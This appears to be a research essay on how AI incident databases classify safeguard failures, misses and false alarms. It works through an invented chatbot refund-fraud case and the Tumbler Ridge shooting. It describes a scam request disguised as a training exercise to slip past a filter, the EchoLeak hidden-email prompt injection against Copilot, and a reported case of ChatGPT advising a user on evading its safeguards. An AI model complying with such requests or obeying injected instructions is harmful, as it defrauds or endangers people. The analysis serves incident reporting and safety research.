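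If attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, a firm that averages 50 misses a month will have 25 or fewer by chance in less than one month in 10,000. A fall of that size is therefore good evidence that the filter has improved. But a firm that averages two harm events a month will have one or none in about 41 percent of months, even if its filter hasn't improved. If the filter does improve and the average falls to one, the firm will still have two or more harm events in about 26 percent of months.

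To see harm events fall from 50 to 25, Firm A would have to compare about 25 months before the repair with 25 months after it. By then it would probably have replaced the model, and the fraudsters would have changed their methods.

However, assuming that misses are independent makes the miss count look more informative than it is, because misuse comes in bursts. If one user finds a wording that works and sends it 40 times, a month that would have had 10 misses has 50, and a drop the next month may only mean that the user lost interest. A miss count is still more informative than a harm count, but by less than one would infer from the raw totals.

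### How other industries record harmless failures

Most AI reporting laws require a report only after harm has occurred. But oil and chemical companies, the nuclear industry and makers of medical devices record at least some failures that hurt nobody.

#### Oil and chemicals

The American Petroleum Institute's standard RP 754 sorts events into four tiers, which CCPS also uses. Tiers 1 and 2 are for leaks of hazardous material from equipment, with the worse consequences in Tier 1. Tier 3 is for near misses, and Tier 4 is for measures of how well a site manages its safety systems.

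A demand on a safety system can trigger a Tier 3 record. A relief valve gets a record whether it opens at the right pressure or sticks, as long as any release stays below the Tier 2 threshold. A plant that logs both outcomes can calculate misses per demand. Tier 3 also includes faults that inspectors find before any demand occurs, such as a vent blocked by rust or an interlock left in bypass. The filter whose sensitivity the shop manager turned down would fit here, even if no fraudster had ever tried the chatbot.

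Events whose consequences pass the threshold move up to Tier 2 or Tier 1, which keeps Tier 3 separate from the harm counts. Companies can compare their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events as a rate per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. CCPS considers Tier 3 too specific to each site for such comparisons and intends it mainly for a company's own use. Leaving Tier 3 out of the comparisons avoids the absurd ranking of Firms A and B, but outsiders then learn little about failures that caused no harm.

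#### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to run the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. According to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009), officials rate an event separately on its effect on people and the environment, its effect on a facility's radiological barriers, and the loss of "defence in depth", the layers of protection against an accident. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's rating.

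The defence-in-depth criterion applies when safety measures have failed or degraded, even if nothing worse happened. The IAEA explains that without it, every harmless failure would be rated zero and the scale could not distinguish a trivial fault from an alarming one. For a running reactor, the rating depends on how badly the protection had degraded, whether an event that required it actually occurred, and how likely such an event was. For many other facilities, officials consider the worst possible outcome and count the independent layers of protection that remained. They can raise the rating by one level if a single cause disabled several protections, or if the event revealed poor procedures or a poor safety culture.

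Counting the remaining layers partly solves the problem of Firm B. If one safeguard fails, a facility with no other layers gets a worse rating than one with three more.

A harmless failure can reach Level 3 at most, and only if the failure of all layers together could have caused an accident of Level 5 or above. This cap keeps harmless failures out of the accident levels, but Levels 2 and 3 contain both these failures and events with minor consequences. Anyone who wants separate totals has to look up the reason for each rating.

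The IAEA also advises against using INES to compare the safety of facilities or countries. Events at Level 2 and above are too few, and their number varies too much from year to year, for comparisons to mean much. Countries also differ in how they report minor events. The scale excludes malicious acts, so it offers no precedent for rating a safeguard that someone has deliberately bypassed.

#### Medical devices

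In the United States, a manufacturer must report a medical device's malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. FDA guidance defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications, which include the claims on its label, or otherwise to perform as intended. The FDA presumes that a malfunction will recur, so the manufacturer can't dismiss it as a one-off. The threshold for "likely" is also low, since any chance that is more than remote meets it.

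Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must normally report every later case. It can stop after two years without another death or serious injury, or earlier if it has data showing that the risk is remote and the FDA grants an exemption.

The FDA distinguishes reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. An injury can count even if the device worked as designed, and the FDA treats inadequate design as a possible cause. Under a similar rule for AI, Firm B would report no malfunctions, because it has no filter to break, but it would have to report serious harms. Firm A would have to report dangerous misses even if nobody lost anything.

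The FDA also addresses the worry that reports of harmless failures would overwhelm a regulator. Since 2018, it has let manufacturers of eligible devices send quarterly summaries of malfunctions, as described in FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. Each summary covers one combination of brand, model and type of problem, and gives the number of malfunctions. Manufacturers must still report every death and serious injury individually.

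### Whether near misses predict disasters

Counting harmless failures is more useful if they give warning of serious accidents. The belief that they do comes largely from Heinrich's 1930s study of workplace accidents, which gave a ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries to one major injury. Safety professionals drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that a company could prevent the major injury at the top by reducing the minor events at the bottom.

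Nobody can check the ratio. The safety writer Fred Manuele objected that Heinrich's original files do not exist and that Heinrich changed the figures in later editions without explanation, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) set out to rid the profession of two "myths" and argued that people too readily accept claims without adequate evidence. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) add in *Heinrich Revisited* that it is unclear whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry.

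Near misses could still predict deaths without a fixed ratio between the two. Moore and colleagues used data on 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with more minor events in one year was more likely to have a fatal event in the next. Each additional near miss was associated with an 8 percent higher probability of a fatal event. But larger mines have more of both, and the figure fell to 2 percent after the team adjusted for hours worked.

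Each permanently disabling injury was associated with a 37 percent higher probability of a fatal event after the same adjustment. The injuries in between, which cost workers days off or needed medical treatment, had no significant effect, so the levels of severity did not form a neat triangle. A triangle did appear when the team grouped mines by the total days of work lost to injury. Mines that lost more than 100 days were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal event the next year as mines that lost none.

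A later study by the same five researchers, Yorio and colleagues, covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and found that each near miss raised the odds of a fatal event by about 3 percent. This time, less severe injuries had a significant effect and disabling injuries did not. The near-miss result is therefore more consistent across the two studies, although they share several years of data. It is still a weak guide to any single mine, because fatal events are rare. The later study included 413 of them, fewer than two for every 100 mines over 12 years, so a mine's chance of one remains very small even after a 3 percent increase.

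The link may be weak partly because the near-miss count was largely a count of roof falls, while most deaths had other causes. In the data from 2000 to 2012, roof falls made up 73 percent of near misses but only 9 percent of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29 percent of deaths but 0.4 percent of near misses. The reporting rules account for much of this difference. Mines must report a roof fall that hurts nobody, but the list of reportable events has no general entry for a truck that nearly hits someone.

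In some industries the relationship is reversed. Yorio and colleagues cite research on commercial aviation in which more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths, and a study in which most US states with high rates of fatal injury had low rates of non-fatal injury. In construction, efforts to reduce already low injury numbers to zero were associated with more deaths, possibly because people under pressure to produce good figures learned to hide problems. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, investigators concluded that injury rates do not effectively predict a site's risk of catastrophe.

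Bellamy's study of 23,000 serious incidents, which Yorio and colleagues also cite, helps reconcile these results. It found that minor events can reveal the causes of major ones, but only when both involve the same type of hazard. A refinery can learn little about its risk of an explosion from slips and cuts, but it may learn a good deal from small leaks.

For AI misuse, this is a reason to count misses separately by type of harm. A fall in the number of refund scams that get past a filter is weak evidence about whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen. Even within one type, the evidence from mines may not apply, because fraudsters look for weaknesses in a safeguard, unlike the hazards in a mine. One miss from which criminals learn a reliable bypass could matter more than 50 that nobody noticed or repeated.

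### One flaw, many attempts, many victims

Suppose that 45 of Firm A's 50 misses came from one trick wording and the other five each came from a different trick. The firm then has 50 misses but only six flaws. Fixing the flaw behind the 45 misses would reduce misses by 90 percent and flaws by 17 percent. Suppose also that one of the firm's two harm events was a fraud with 200 victims and the other had one victim. Counting victims instead of events gives 201 instead of two, with nearly all the victims from one event.

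Other record-keepers set their unit of counting by rule. CCPS counts one event for each pressure vessel with dangerously thin walls, however many measurements reveal the problem. The FDA wants one report for each patient and event, even if several people describe it. The mining researchers counted fatal events instead of deaths, so the 29 deaths at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010 counted as one event. The choice of unit can change how serious an event appears. Japan's Fukushima nuclear accident went from Level 5 to Level 7 on INES when officials combined the events at three reactors into one, according to Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale*.

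The AI Incident Database groups an event with an earlier one as a "variant" if the two share the same causes, harms and AI system. This works well for a single flaw that many people exploit, but it makes the number of incidents a poor measure of how often something happens, because one entry may cover several frauds.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) groups incidents by cause to catch problems that look minor one at a time. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, financial firms must combine computer incidents that share a root cause and compare the total with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or a financial impact above €100,000. The AI laws that Gomez and colleagues examined assess each incident on its own.

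If an AI law adopted the €100,000 threshold and 200 victims of the chatbot fraud each lost €20, the losses would total €4,000, far below the threshold. Twenty-six such frauds through the same flaw would together exceed it. But if each fraud took place at a different shop, requiring shops to combine their own incidents would not help, because each would have only one. The filter firm or a regulator would have to notice the common flaw.

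Grouping by root cause also requires someone to settle the cause before finishing the count. Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of shared cause for AI incidents: technical, capability-related and contextual. If the 26 frauds involve the same filter but different models and tricks, an investigator who blames the filter will count one incident, while one who blames the tricks could count as many as 26.

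### When the safeguard does the harm

A safeguard can also fail by raising a false alarm. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's empty Doritos bag for a firearm. Armed police handcuffed the student before establishing that there was no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*. The system was a safeguard against guns, not against misuse of AI, but anyone counting the failures of chatbot filters faces the same problem with false alarms.

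A count of misses would leave Kenwood out because there was no gun for the detector to miss. One of CCPS's Tier 3 measures has a similar gap, since it counts calls on a mechanical shutdown system only when they come from a valid signal.

A harm count does include it. OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* classes the case as an incident because the false alert led to the student's detention and distress. People were involved in checking the alert, and in one news story on the page, an official blames human error instead of the detector. The OECD monitor's automated assessment still treats the system's mistake as pivotal.

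The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for a false gun alert from Omnilert's system at Parkville High School, after which students reportedly had to move. A database that grouped false alarms only when the harms matched would have reason to separate this alert from the one that led to handcuffing, but an engineer looking for a flaw in the detector would want them grouped together.

A safeguard therefore needs a false-alarm rate as well as a miss rate. Suppose Firm A also handles 100,000 legitimate requests a month and wrongly blocks 100 of them. It makes its filter stricter, which halves its misses to 25 and its expected harm events to one. The stricter filter also wrongly blocks 1,000 legitimate requests, which the miss count leaves out. Most of the extra 900 people will lose a minute rewording a question, which may be acceptable if it prevents one fraud a month. If the firm also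 bans the users it flags or reports them to the police, a single false alarm could do more harm than the fraud.

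## How the taxonomies record the cause

Once a database accepts the chatbot fraud as an incident, an editor has to fill in the fields that describe its cause. The recorded cause depends heavily on the taxonomy, the set of categories the editor chooses from. Some taxonomies allow only one main cause and others allow several. Few have anywhere to record that a safeguard was in place and failed.

To compare the taxonomies fairly, we assume for each one that all five events in the fraud took place, from the attempt to the 200 losses, and that the fraudster disguised the request as a staff training exercise.

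### Schemes with one main cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks drawn from published documents, has a causal taxonomy with three fields. *Entity* is the main cause, which can be human, AI or other. *Intent* is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

Even the first field is hard to fill in for the chatbot fraud, because the case fits the definitions of both an AI-caused and a human-caused risk. Under the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, a risk belongs to AI if it arises from the system's own actions, "such as generating harmful content", and to humans if it arises from their actions, including "improper use of AI systems". In the fraud, an AI system generated harmful content because a human used it improperly.

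The human category is also very broad. It includes choosing poor training data, so an engineer at the filter firm would get the same entity code as the fraudster. Only the other two fields can separate them:

| Main cause the editor chooses | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's request | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| The model's compliance | AI | Unclear | Post-deployment |
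| The filter firm's poor training data | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| The shop manager's decision to make the filter less sensitive | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment |

Intent is unclear in the second row because the definition does not settle whose goal matters. The developer did not expect its model to write a scam, but the fraudster did.

The database's totals suggest that this combination is common. Of 988 classified incidents, 699 have AI as the main cause, 281 have a human and eight have "other". 416 of the incidents are intentional, so at least 127 intentional incidents must have AI as the main cause, even if all 289 in the human and "other" groups were intentional. Some may involve systems built to deceive, which the definition of intent explicitly covers. Others may be frauds and deepfakes in which the tool was recorded as the cause instead of the person using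 it. Either way, the 699 is not a count of AI systems that went wrong on their own.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, uses the same three fields but drops "other" from each. That leaves eight possible causal types, and each incident gets exactly one, so a coder who can't decide whether the fraudster or the model was the cause still has to pick one.

MIT also has a domain taxonomy, which sorts incidents by type of risk. The chatbot fraud could go in at least three of its subdomains:

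- **Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation**, under malicious actors and misuse, because the fraudster used AI to cheat people.
- **AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks**, under privacy and security, because the fraudster manipulated the model into producing unsafe output.
- **Lack of capability or robustness**, under system failures, because the filter did not work reliably on a disguised request.

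*RiskNet* lets an incident have several domains, so it could record all three. If a database allows only one, the choice affects which problem looks largest. The AI Incident Database's page shows 283 incidents under malicious use and 261 under system failures. Moving 12 incidents involving bypassed safeguards from the first category to the second would make system failures the larger category.

Neither MIT taxonomy has a field for a safeguard. An editor who chooses "lack of capability or robustness" does not record whether the model or the filter lacked it.

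### Misuse, attack or failure

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, derives six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents. Three are intentional: harm by design, AI misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which comes from putting a working system in an unsuitable setting. When several mechanisms operate at once, Hoffmann counts them all, so the scheme does not always give an incident a single cause.

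The chatbot fraud is clearly misuse, since the user intended harm and the companies did not. It may also be an attack, because the story about a training exercise is arguably a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. Hoffmann classes jailbreaks as attacks and notes that people often carry out attacks to make misuse possible.

If the model had written the messages without any story, there would have been no attack to record. A weak safeguard can therefore lead to fewer recorded attacks than a strong one, because nobody needs a trick to get past it.

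It is harder to say whether the filter's miss is an AI failure. Hoffmann counts errors and malfunctions as failures, and the filter did misjudge a scam. But Hoffmann also argues that models lack the context to recognise malicious intent, so guardrails that stop phishing emails would probably stop legitimate emails too. If the scam messages looked just like genuine refund notices, the filter may have done as well as any filter could from the text alone, so passing them wasn't obviously an error.

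Outsiders often lack the information to identify even the mechanism. When Hoffmann applied the mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents, 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the perpetrators had misused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm. In those cases an editor can't know whether there was a safeguard, let alone whether it failed. The scheme also has no separate field for safeguards.

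### The OECD's direct and indirect links

The OECD's common reporting form allows several causes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, and one of the seven mandatory ones is how the AI system relates to the incident. Annex C lists six possible links, and whoever submits the report can select all that apply or add others.

| Link | Type | When it applies | The OECD's example |
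|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Direct | A malfunction or wrong output is the primary reason for the incident | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | Direct | The system played a secondary role | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | Direct | The system did not detect or respond to something it was expected to handle | A fraud detector does not flag suspicious transactions |
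| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Indirect | A user trusts the system too much, or uses it maliciously | A physician accepts a wrong treatment; someone uses a security system to watch people without their consent |
| Human error | Indirect | A developer, operator or user makes a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | Indirect | The system works as intended but breaks the law | A system breaches data protection rules |

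The OECD's example of "failure to act" is a system that misses fraud, which fits the shop's filter almost perfectly. The model's role fits intentional misuse, where the system "may function as intended" but somebody uses it maliciously. The filter's link to the losses is therefore direct, and the model's is indirect.

Oddly, the form places the filter closer to the harm than the model is, even though the model wrote the words that persuaded 200 people to pay and the filter only let those words through.

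This seems to be because "direct" refers to how well the system performed. A detector that misses fraud has performed badly, while a model that writes what its user requested has, in a sense, done its job. The categories are consistent on that reading, but "direct" means something like "through the system's own fault", and anyone who takes it to mean "close to the harm" will misread the record.

The submitter could also argue that the model malfunctioned, because its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. "Direct cause" or "contributing factor" would then apply to the model as well. If the developer had never trained the model to refuse, writing the scam would not be a malfunction, and only the indirect link would remain. A developer that tried to prevent fraud could therefore be linked to it more directly than one that did not.

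A missing filter has the same effect. "Failure to act" requires a system that was expected to handle the problem, so a shop with no filter would have nothing to record under that heading. Its decision to go without one might count as operator error, which includes inadequate monitoring, but the decision is an indirect cause. A manager's decision to set a filter's sensitivity too low is also an indirect cause, even though the resulting miss is a direct one.

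The form's links describe the incident as a whole rather than each system, so a record with both "failure to act" and "intentional misuse" could refer to a filter and a model or to a single system unless the submitter explains further. The form also puts overreliance and misuse in one category, so its total would count physicians who relied too heavily on a system together with fraudsters. An optional checkbox for "unintended/wrongful" use only partly solves this, because it combines unintended use with wrongful use.

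None of the 29 criteria is specifically about safeguards. The closest is an optional criterion for actions taken, such as prevention and mitigation, where a shop could mention its filter. "Failure to act" can record that an AI safeguard failed, but it does not naturally cover a simple list of banned words or a human reviewer who ignored an alert.

### Technical causes and the evidence for them

According to its *List of taxonomies*, the AI Incident Database applies three: MIT's, CSET's harm taxonomy, and Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). GMF covers what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault led to the harm. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for incidents about which outsiders know little, as they explain in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Annotators link each classification to passages in the news reports and mark it "known"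 if they are nearly certain or "potential" if they are less sure.

For the chatbot fraud, the goal is known, because the shop visibly uses the chatbot for customer service. The method is probably known too, since nearly all such chatbots run on the same type of neural network. The failure is much less certain, because news reports would be unlikely to include the fraudster's exact request or the filter's score. An annotator could therefore list a weak filter only as a potential cause.

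The fraudster would not appear among the causes, because GMF covers only technical ones. In Pittaras and McGregor's worked example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic post saying "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The failure causes listed are biased and limited training data. The police's decision to arrest him over a post is not listed, because it is not a technical fault.

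GMF has no field for safeguards, but its tags are open, so annotators could add one for a failed filter. Its main advantage over the other schemes is that it records uncertainty by labeling classifications as known or potential. When Pittaras and McGregor had worked through about 12 percent of the database, the classifications were split roughly evenly between the two. A chart that left out these labels would make the causes look far better established than they are.

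Annotators look up similar past incidents when choosing a cause, so if they blamed weak filters for earlier chatbot frauds, they will be more inclined to do so again. This makes the labels more consistent, but it can spread an early mistake.

A more detailed scheme would require more information than the news provides. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) proposed one for AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They cite an incident in which a chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities. The cause recorded under the GMF method was "distributional bias", but an investigator with access to the developer's records might learn that the bias came from the instructions given to the people rating the chatbot's answers.

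Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three groups, and the chatbot fraud has candidates in each:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the model's training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, which is the code that surrounds the model and handles its inputs and outputs. The filter would count as scaffolding that worked poorly, and the model's willingness to write the scam could come from training that did not teach it to refuse reliably.
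- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion. Here they include the fraudster's false story.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the system notices, interprets, decides or acts. The model appears to have misread the user's intentions, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the category does not assume a human-like mind.

The filter therefore has a place in this scheme, but other safeguards don't share it. Trained refusals belong under learning methods, and account monitoring and human review have no obvious entry. The scheme also has no entry for decisions by a company's managers, although the aviation scheme that inspired it has a level for organisational influences. If the shop's manager had turned the filter down, the record would list bad scaffolding as the only cause.

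Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The missing or inadequate filters were a system factor, and the malicious email was a contextual one. The cognitive error was less clear, because public information did not show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway.

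To settle such questions, investigators need logs from every component, including the filter. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years when it detects a violation of its rules. Under a policy like this, the log of a blocked scam could be kept for two years because the scam was detected, while the log of a scam that nobody noticed would be kept for only 30 days. If the first victims complained after two months, the evidence of how the safeguard failed might already be gone.

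### How often the records mention safeguards

Two recent collections have explicit categories for safeguards. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They labelled each incident with all the relevant categories from a list of 14 "failure modes". These included "failure of safety guardrails" and a lack of robustness against adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave.

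The chatbot fraud could get both of these codes, along with malicious use. Li and colleagues already code some incidents this way. When lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, they recorded both the model's hallucination and the lawyers' failure to check it, because the harm required both. The fraud likewise required a person who misused the chatbot and safeguards that let the messages through.

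In practice, incidents coded as both malicious use and a safeguard weakness must be rare. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 incidents, guardrail failures in 13 and weakness against adversarial prompts in 19. Even if the last two groups did not overlap and consisted entirely of malicious use, 166 of the 198 malicious incidents would have neither code.

The 13 cases are not a reliable count of safeguard failures. Many of the incidents involved deepfakes, and where the team could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was based on an openly available model. People can often run such a model themselves without safeguards. Li and colleagues also warn that guardrail problems may be underreported, since companies have little reason to publicise them. The 13 are also not all misses, because the category includes safety features that cause a new problem, as a false alarm might.

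*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the schemes to recording what happened to the shop's filter. It collects 487 public records of AI agents that caused harm or proved vulnerable. Its scheme has fields for the type of guardrail, whether someone bypassed it and what the company did afterwards. If a source does not mention a guardrail, the coder enters "unknown" instead of assuming there was none.

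In 390 of the 487 records (80 percent), the entries are empty because the sources did not show how the controls had performed. The team therefore left these fields out of its statistics. Other databases that rely on public sources would have the same problem if they added a safeguard field.

The chatbot fraud might not qualify for the registry. A record must involve something specific to agents, such as using tools or retrieving data, and the registry excludes ordinary text-only jailbreaks unless there was a concrete failure of a security or safety control. The filter's miss might count as such a failure, but the shop's chatbot would probably also need to do something like look up customers' orders.

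If the fraud did qualify, the trigger would be misuse and the causal role would be "human acted on output", because the fraudster sent the messages. If the chatbot had sent them itself, the role would be "agent acted". An incident can have only one causal role, and the team marked the role as debatable in 113 records.

The registry's term "safety failure" could easily mislead, because it applies only when there was no adversary, as when an agent runs a destructive command that no attacker prompted. The chatbot fraud would therefore be classed as "in the wild", along with other real attacks, and not as a safety failure, even though two safeguards failed.

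### Whether coders agree

If two trained people would code the same incident differently, differences between the totals may be due more to the coders than to the incidents. There is little published evidence on whether trained coders agree.

Li and colleagues had two people code a random 10 percent of the incidents together as training, then code the rest independently. The pair discussed every disagreement until they agreed, but the paper does not report how many there were. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records. Because the reviewer could see the existing labels, the team did not present this as independent coding or calculate a rate of agreement. Hoffmann reports the coding of the 200 incidents as the author's own analysis and gives no agreement figure either.

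CSET's earlier work had a stricter procedure. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators independently classified every incident, and the classifications then went through peer review and random quality checks. Having two independent classifications makes it possible to measure agreement between annotators, but the procedure alone does not show how high it was.

Coders can agree by chance, so a simple percentage of agreement would not be enough. If two people assigned MIT's labels at random, in the same proportions as in the AI Incident Database, they would agree on the entity about 58 percent of the time, since most incidents are labeled "AI". They would agree on timing about 94 percent of the time, since 958 of the 988 incidents are labeled post-deployment.

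Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two coders agreed on the entity in 80 percent of cases, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For timing, 80 percent agreement would be worse than chance.

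Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement as a useful sign that a failure is opaque or hard to diagnose. That is often reasonable, but vague categories also cause disagreement. Two coders could know every fact about the chatbot fraud and still disagree over whether its main cause was human or AI, because MIT's definitions fit both.

An automatic classifier assigned the MIT labels in the AI Incident Database, and it can cover far more incidents than a small team could. The MIT AI Risk Repository also displays a confidence level for each classification. But a classifier can label incidents consistently and with high confidence and still be wrong. Only a comparison with careful human coding would show how often its labels are correct.

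The classifier may assign a specific entity too often. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes how MIT's researchers applied the causal taxonomy to 1,725 risks from published documents and found that 136 of them, or 8 percent, did not contain enough information to classify. The classifier put fewer than 1 percent of incidents in the "other" category for entity, which is meant for ambiguous cases. The comparison is rough, because a news story about a specific fraud may be easier to code than an abstract risk. Still, it would be worth checking whether the classifier assigns a specific entity where a person would choose "other".

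Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure mode and that most harm fell on people who had not used the AI system. A 2024 study by Velázquez and colleagues, which used language models to classify 639 incidents, found mostly non-malicious harm to the systems' own users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, the only kind they studied. That is plausible, but they used human coders, so the coding method could also explain part of the difference.

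### Using several taxonomies at once

Sidhu and colleagues defend using several taxonomies, arguing that they answer different questions. GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy classify why an incident happened, while CSET's harm taxonomy and MIT's domains classify what harm it did. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) similarly describes CSET's harm taxonomy and GMF as serving distinct goals. CSET's taxonomy can therefore record the chatbot fraud as a financial loss and GMF can record it as a potential filter failure without contradiction.

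This is a good argument for combining a taxonomy of harms with a taxonomy of causes, but a weaker one for combining several taxonomies of causes. MIT's causal fields, CSET's mechanisms, the OECD's links and the failure modes of Li and colleagues all classify why the fraud happened, but they classify it differently, and no one can reliably translate between them. An incident recorded as "failure to act" under the OECD's scheme might be "AI" in MIT's if the filter was simply poor, or "human" if the cause was the data its makers chose.

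A taxonomy can change as people reuse it. MIT's domain taxonomy has 23 subdomains in the AI Incident Database, 24 in Sidhu and colleagues' count, and 25 in *RiskNet*. Anyone comparing totals from the three would first have to find out what changed. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* encourages users to adapt its framework, but CSET documents its own modifications and definitions in one place so that others can trace them. The AI Incident Database leaves each taxonomy to the people who contributed it, so no one is specifically responsible for reconciling them.

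Using several taxonomies together also helps only if editors apply them to the same incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but that most reports had only basic information and few taxonomy labels. CSET's annotators had covered just over 200 incidents by 2025, and Hoffmann acknowledges that these were not chosen at random. Anyone studying which technical failures lead to which harms therefore has a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

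The alternative, one compulsory scheme, would make totals comparable by imposing a single answer to a disputed question. Under MIT's scheme, every incident would have one main cause, and the filter's part in the fraud would usually go unrecorded. Losing some comparability seems better than that, provided the record includes which safeguards were in place, whether each one acted, and who was responsible for it. A later researcher could then recode the incident under any scheme. Without those facts, more taxonomies would only add more labels based on the same news story.

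The table shows how each scheme would code the fraud.

| Scheme | Likely code for the chatbot fraud | Several causes allowed? | Field for a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment, if the editor chooses the fraudster as the main cause | No | No |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Fraud and scams, though security attacks or lack of robustness would also fit | Depends on the database | No |
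| CSET mechanisms | AI misuse, probably an attack, and possibly an AI failure | Yes | No |
| OECD Annex C | Failure to act (direct) for the filter, and intentional misuse (indirect) for the model | Yes | No, but "failure to act" fits an AI filter |
| GMF | A technical failure, marked "potential" | Yes, if technical | No, but annotators can add a tag |
| Ezell and colleagues | Ineffective scaffolding, a false story as context, and a misreading of the user's intentions | Yes | Partly, because filters count as scaffolding |
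| Li and colleagues | Malicious use, plus guardrail failure if the news reports mention it | Yes | Yes, as a failure mode |
| Agent Incident Registry | Possibly out of scope; otherwise misuse, "human acted on output", and a bypassed guardrail | One causal role, but several guardrail types | Yes, but usually "unknown" |

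## Two school shootings as the incident records describe them

Editors who record real cases know far less about them than we know about the invented fraud, and they can classify the same facts in very different ways. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned the user's account eight months earlier but had not told the police about it. In January 2025, a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. An AI system there, built only to spot guns, raised no alert on the student's weapon.

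### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), employees debated whether to notify the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and the company banned the account. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them.

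The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the attack, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

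In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI wrote that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. They now cover users who may pose an imminent risk without having discussed a target, a weapon or a time. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it found that account today. Global News asked when the changes had taken effect but did not report an answer. In April, DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

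The contents of the flagged chats are still in dispute. One of the lawsuits alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If the chats did contain plans, the decision that the risk was not credible and imminent is harder to defend. The British Columbia government, which is also suing, asserts that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

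It is also unclear how much ChatGPT helped. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two later Mother Jones articles, which reported that ChatGPT had given the shooter advice about weapon equipment and about getting round its own safeguards. At least one of the articles relied on unnamed sources. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December. The order excludes logs about weapons and explosives, which the parties may submit under seal, so the logs that would best show whether ChatGPT gave practical help may not become public.

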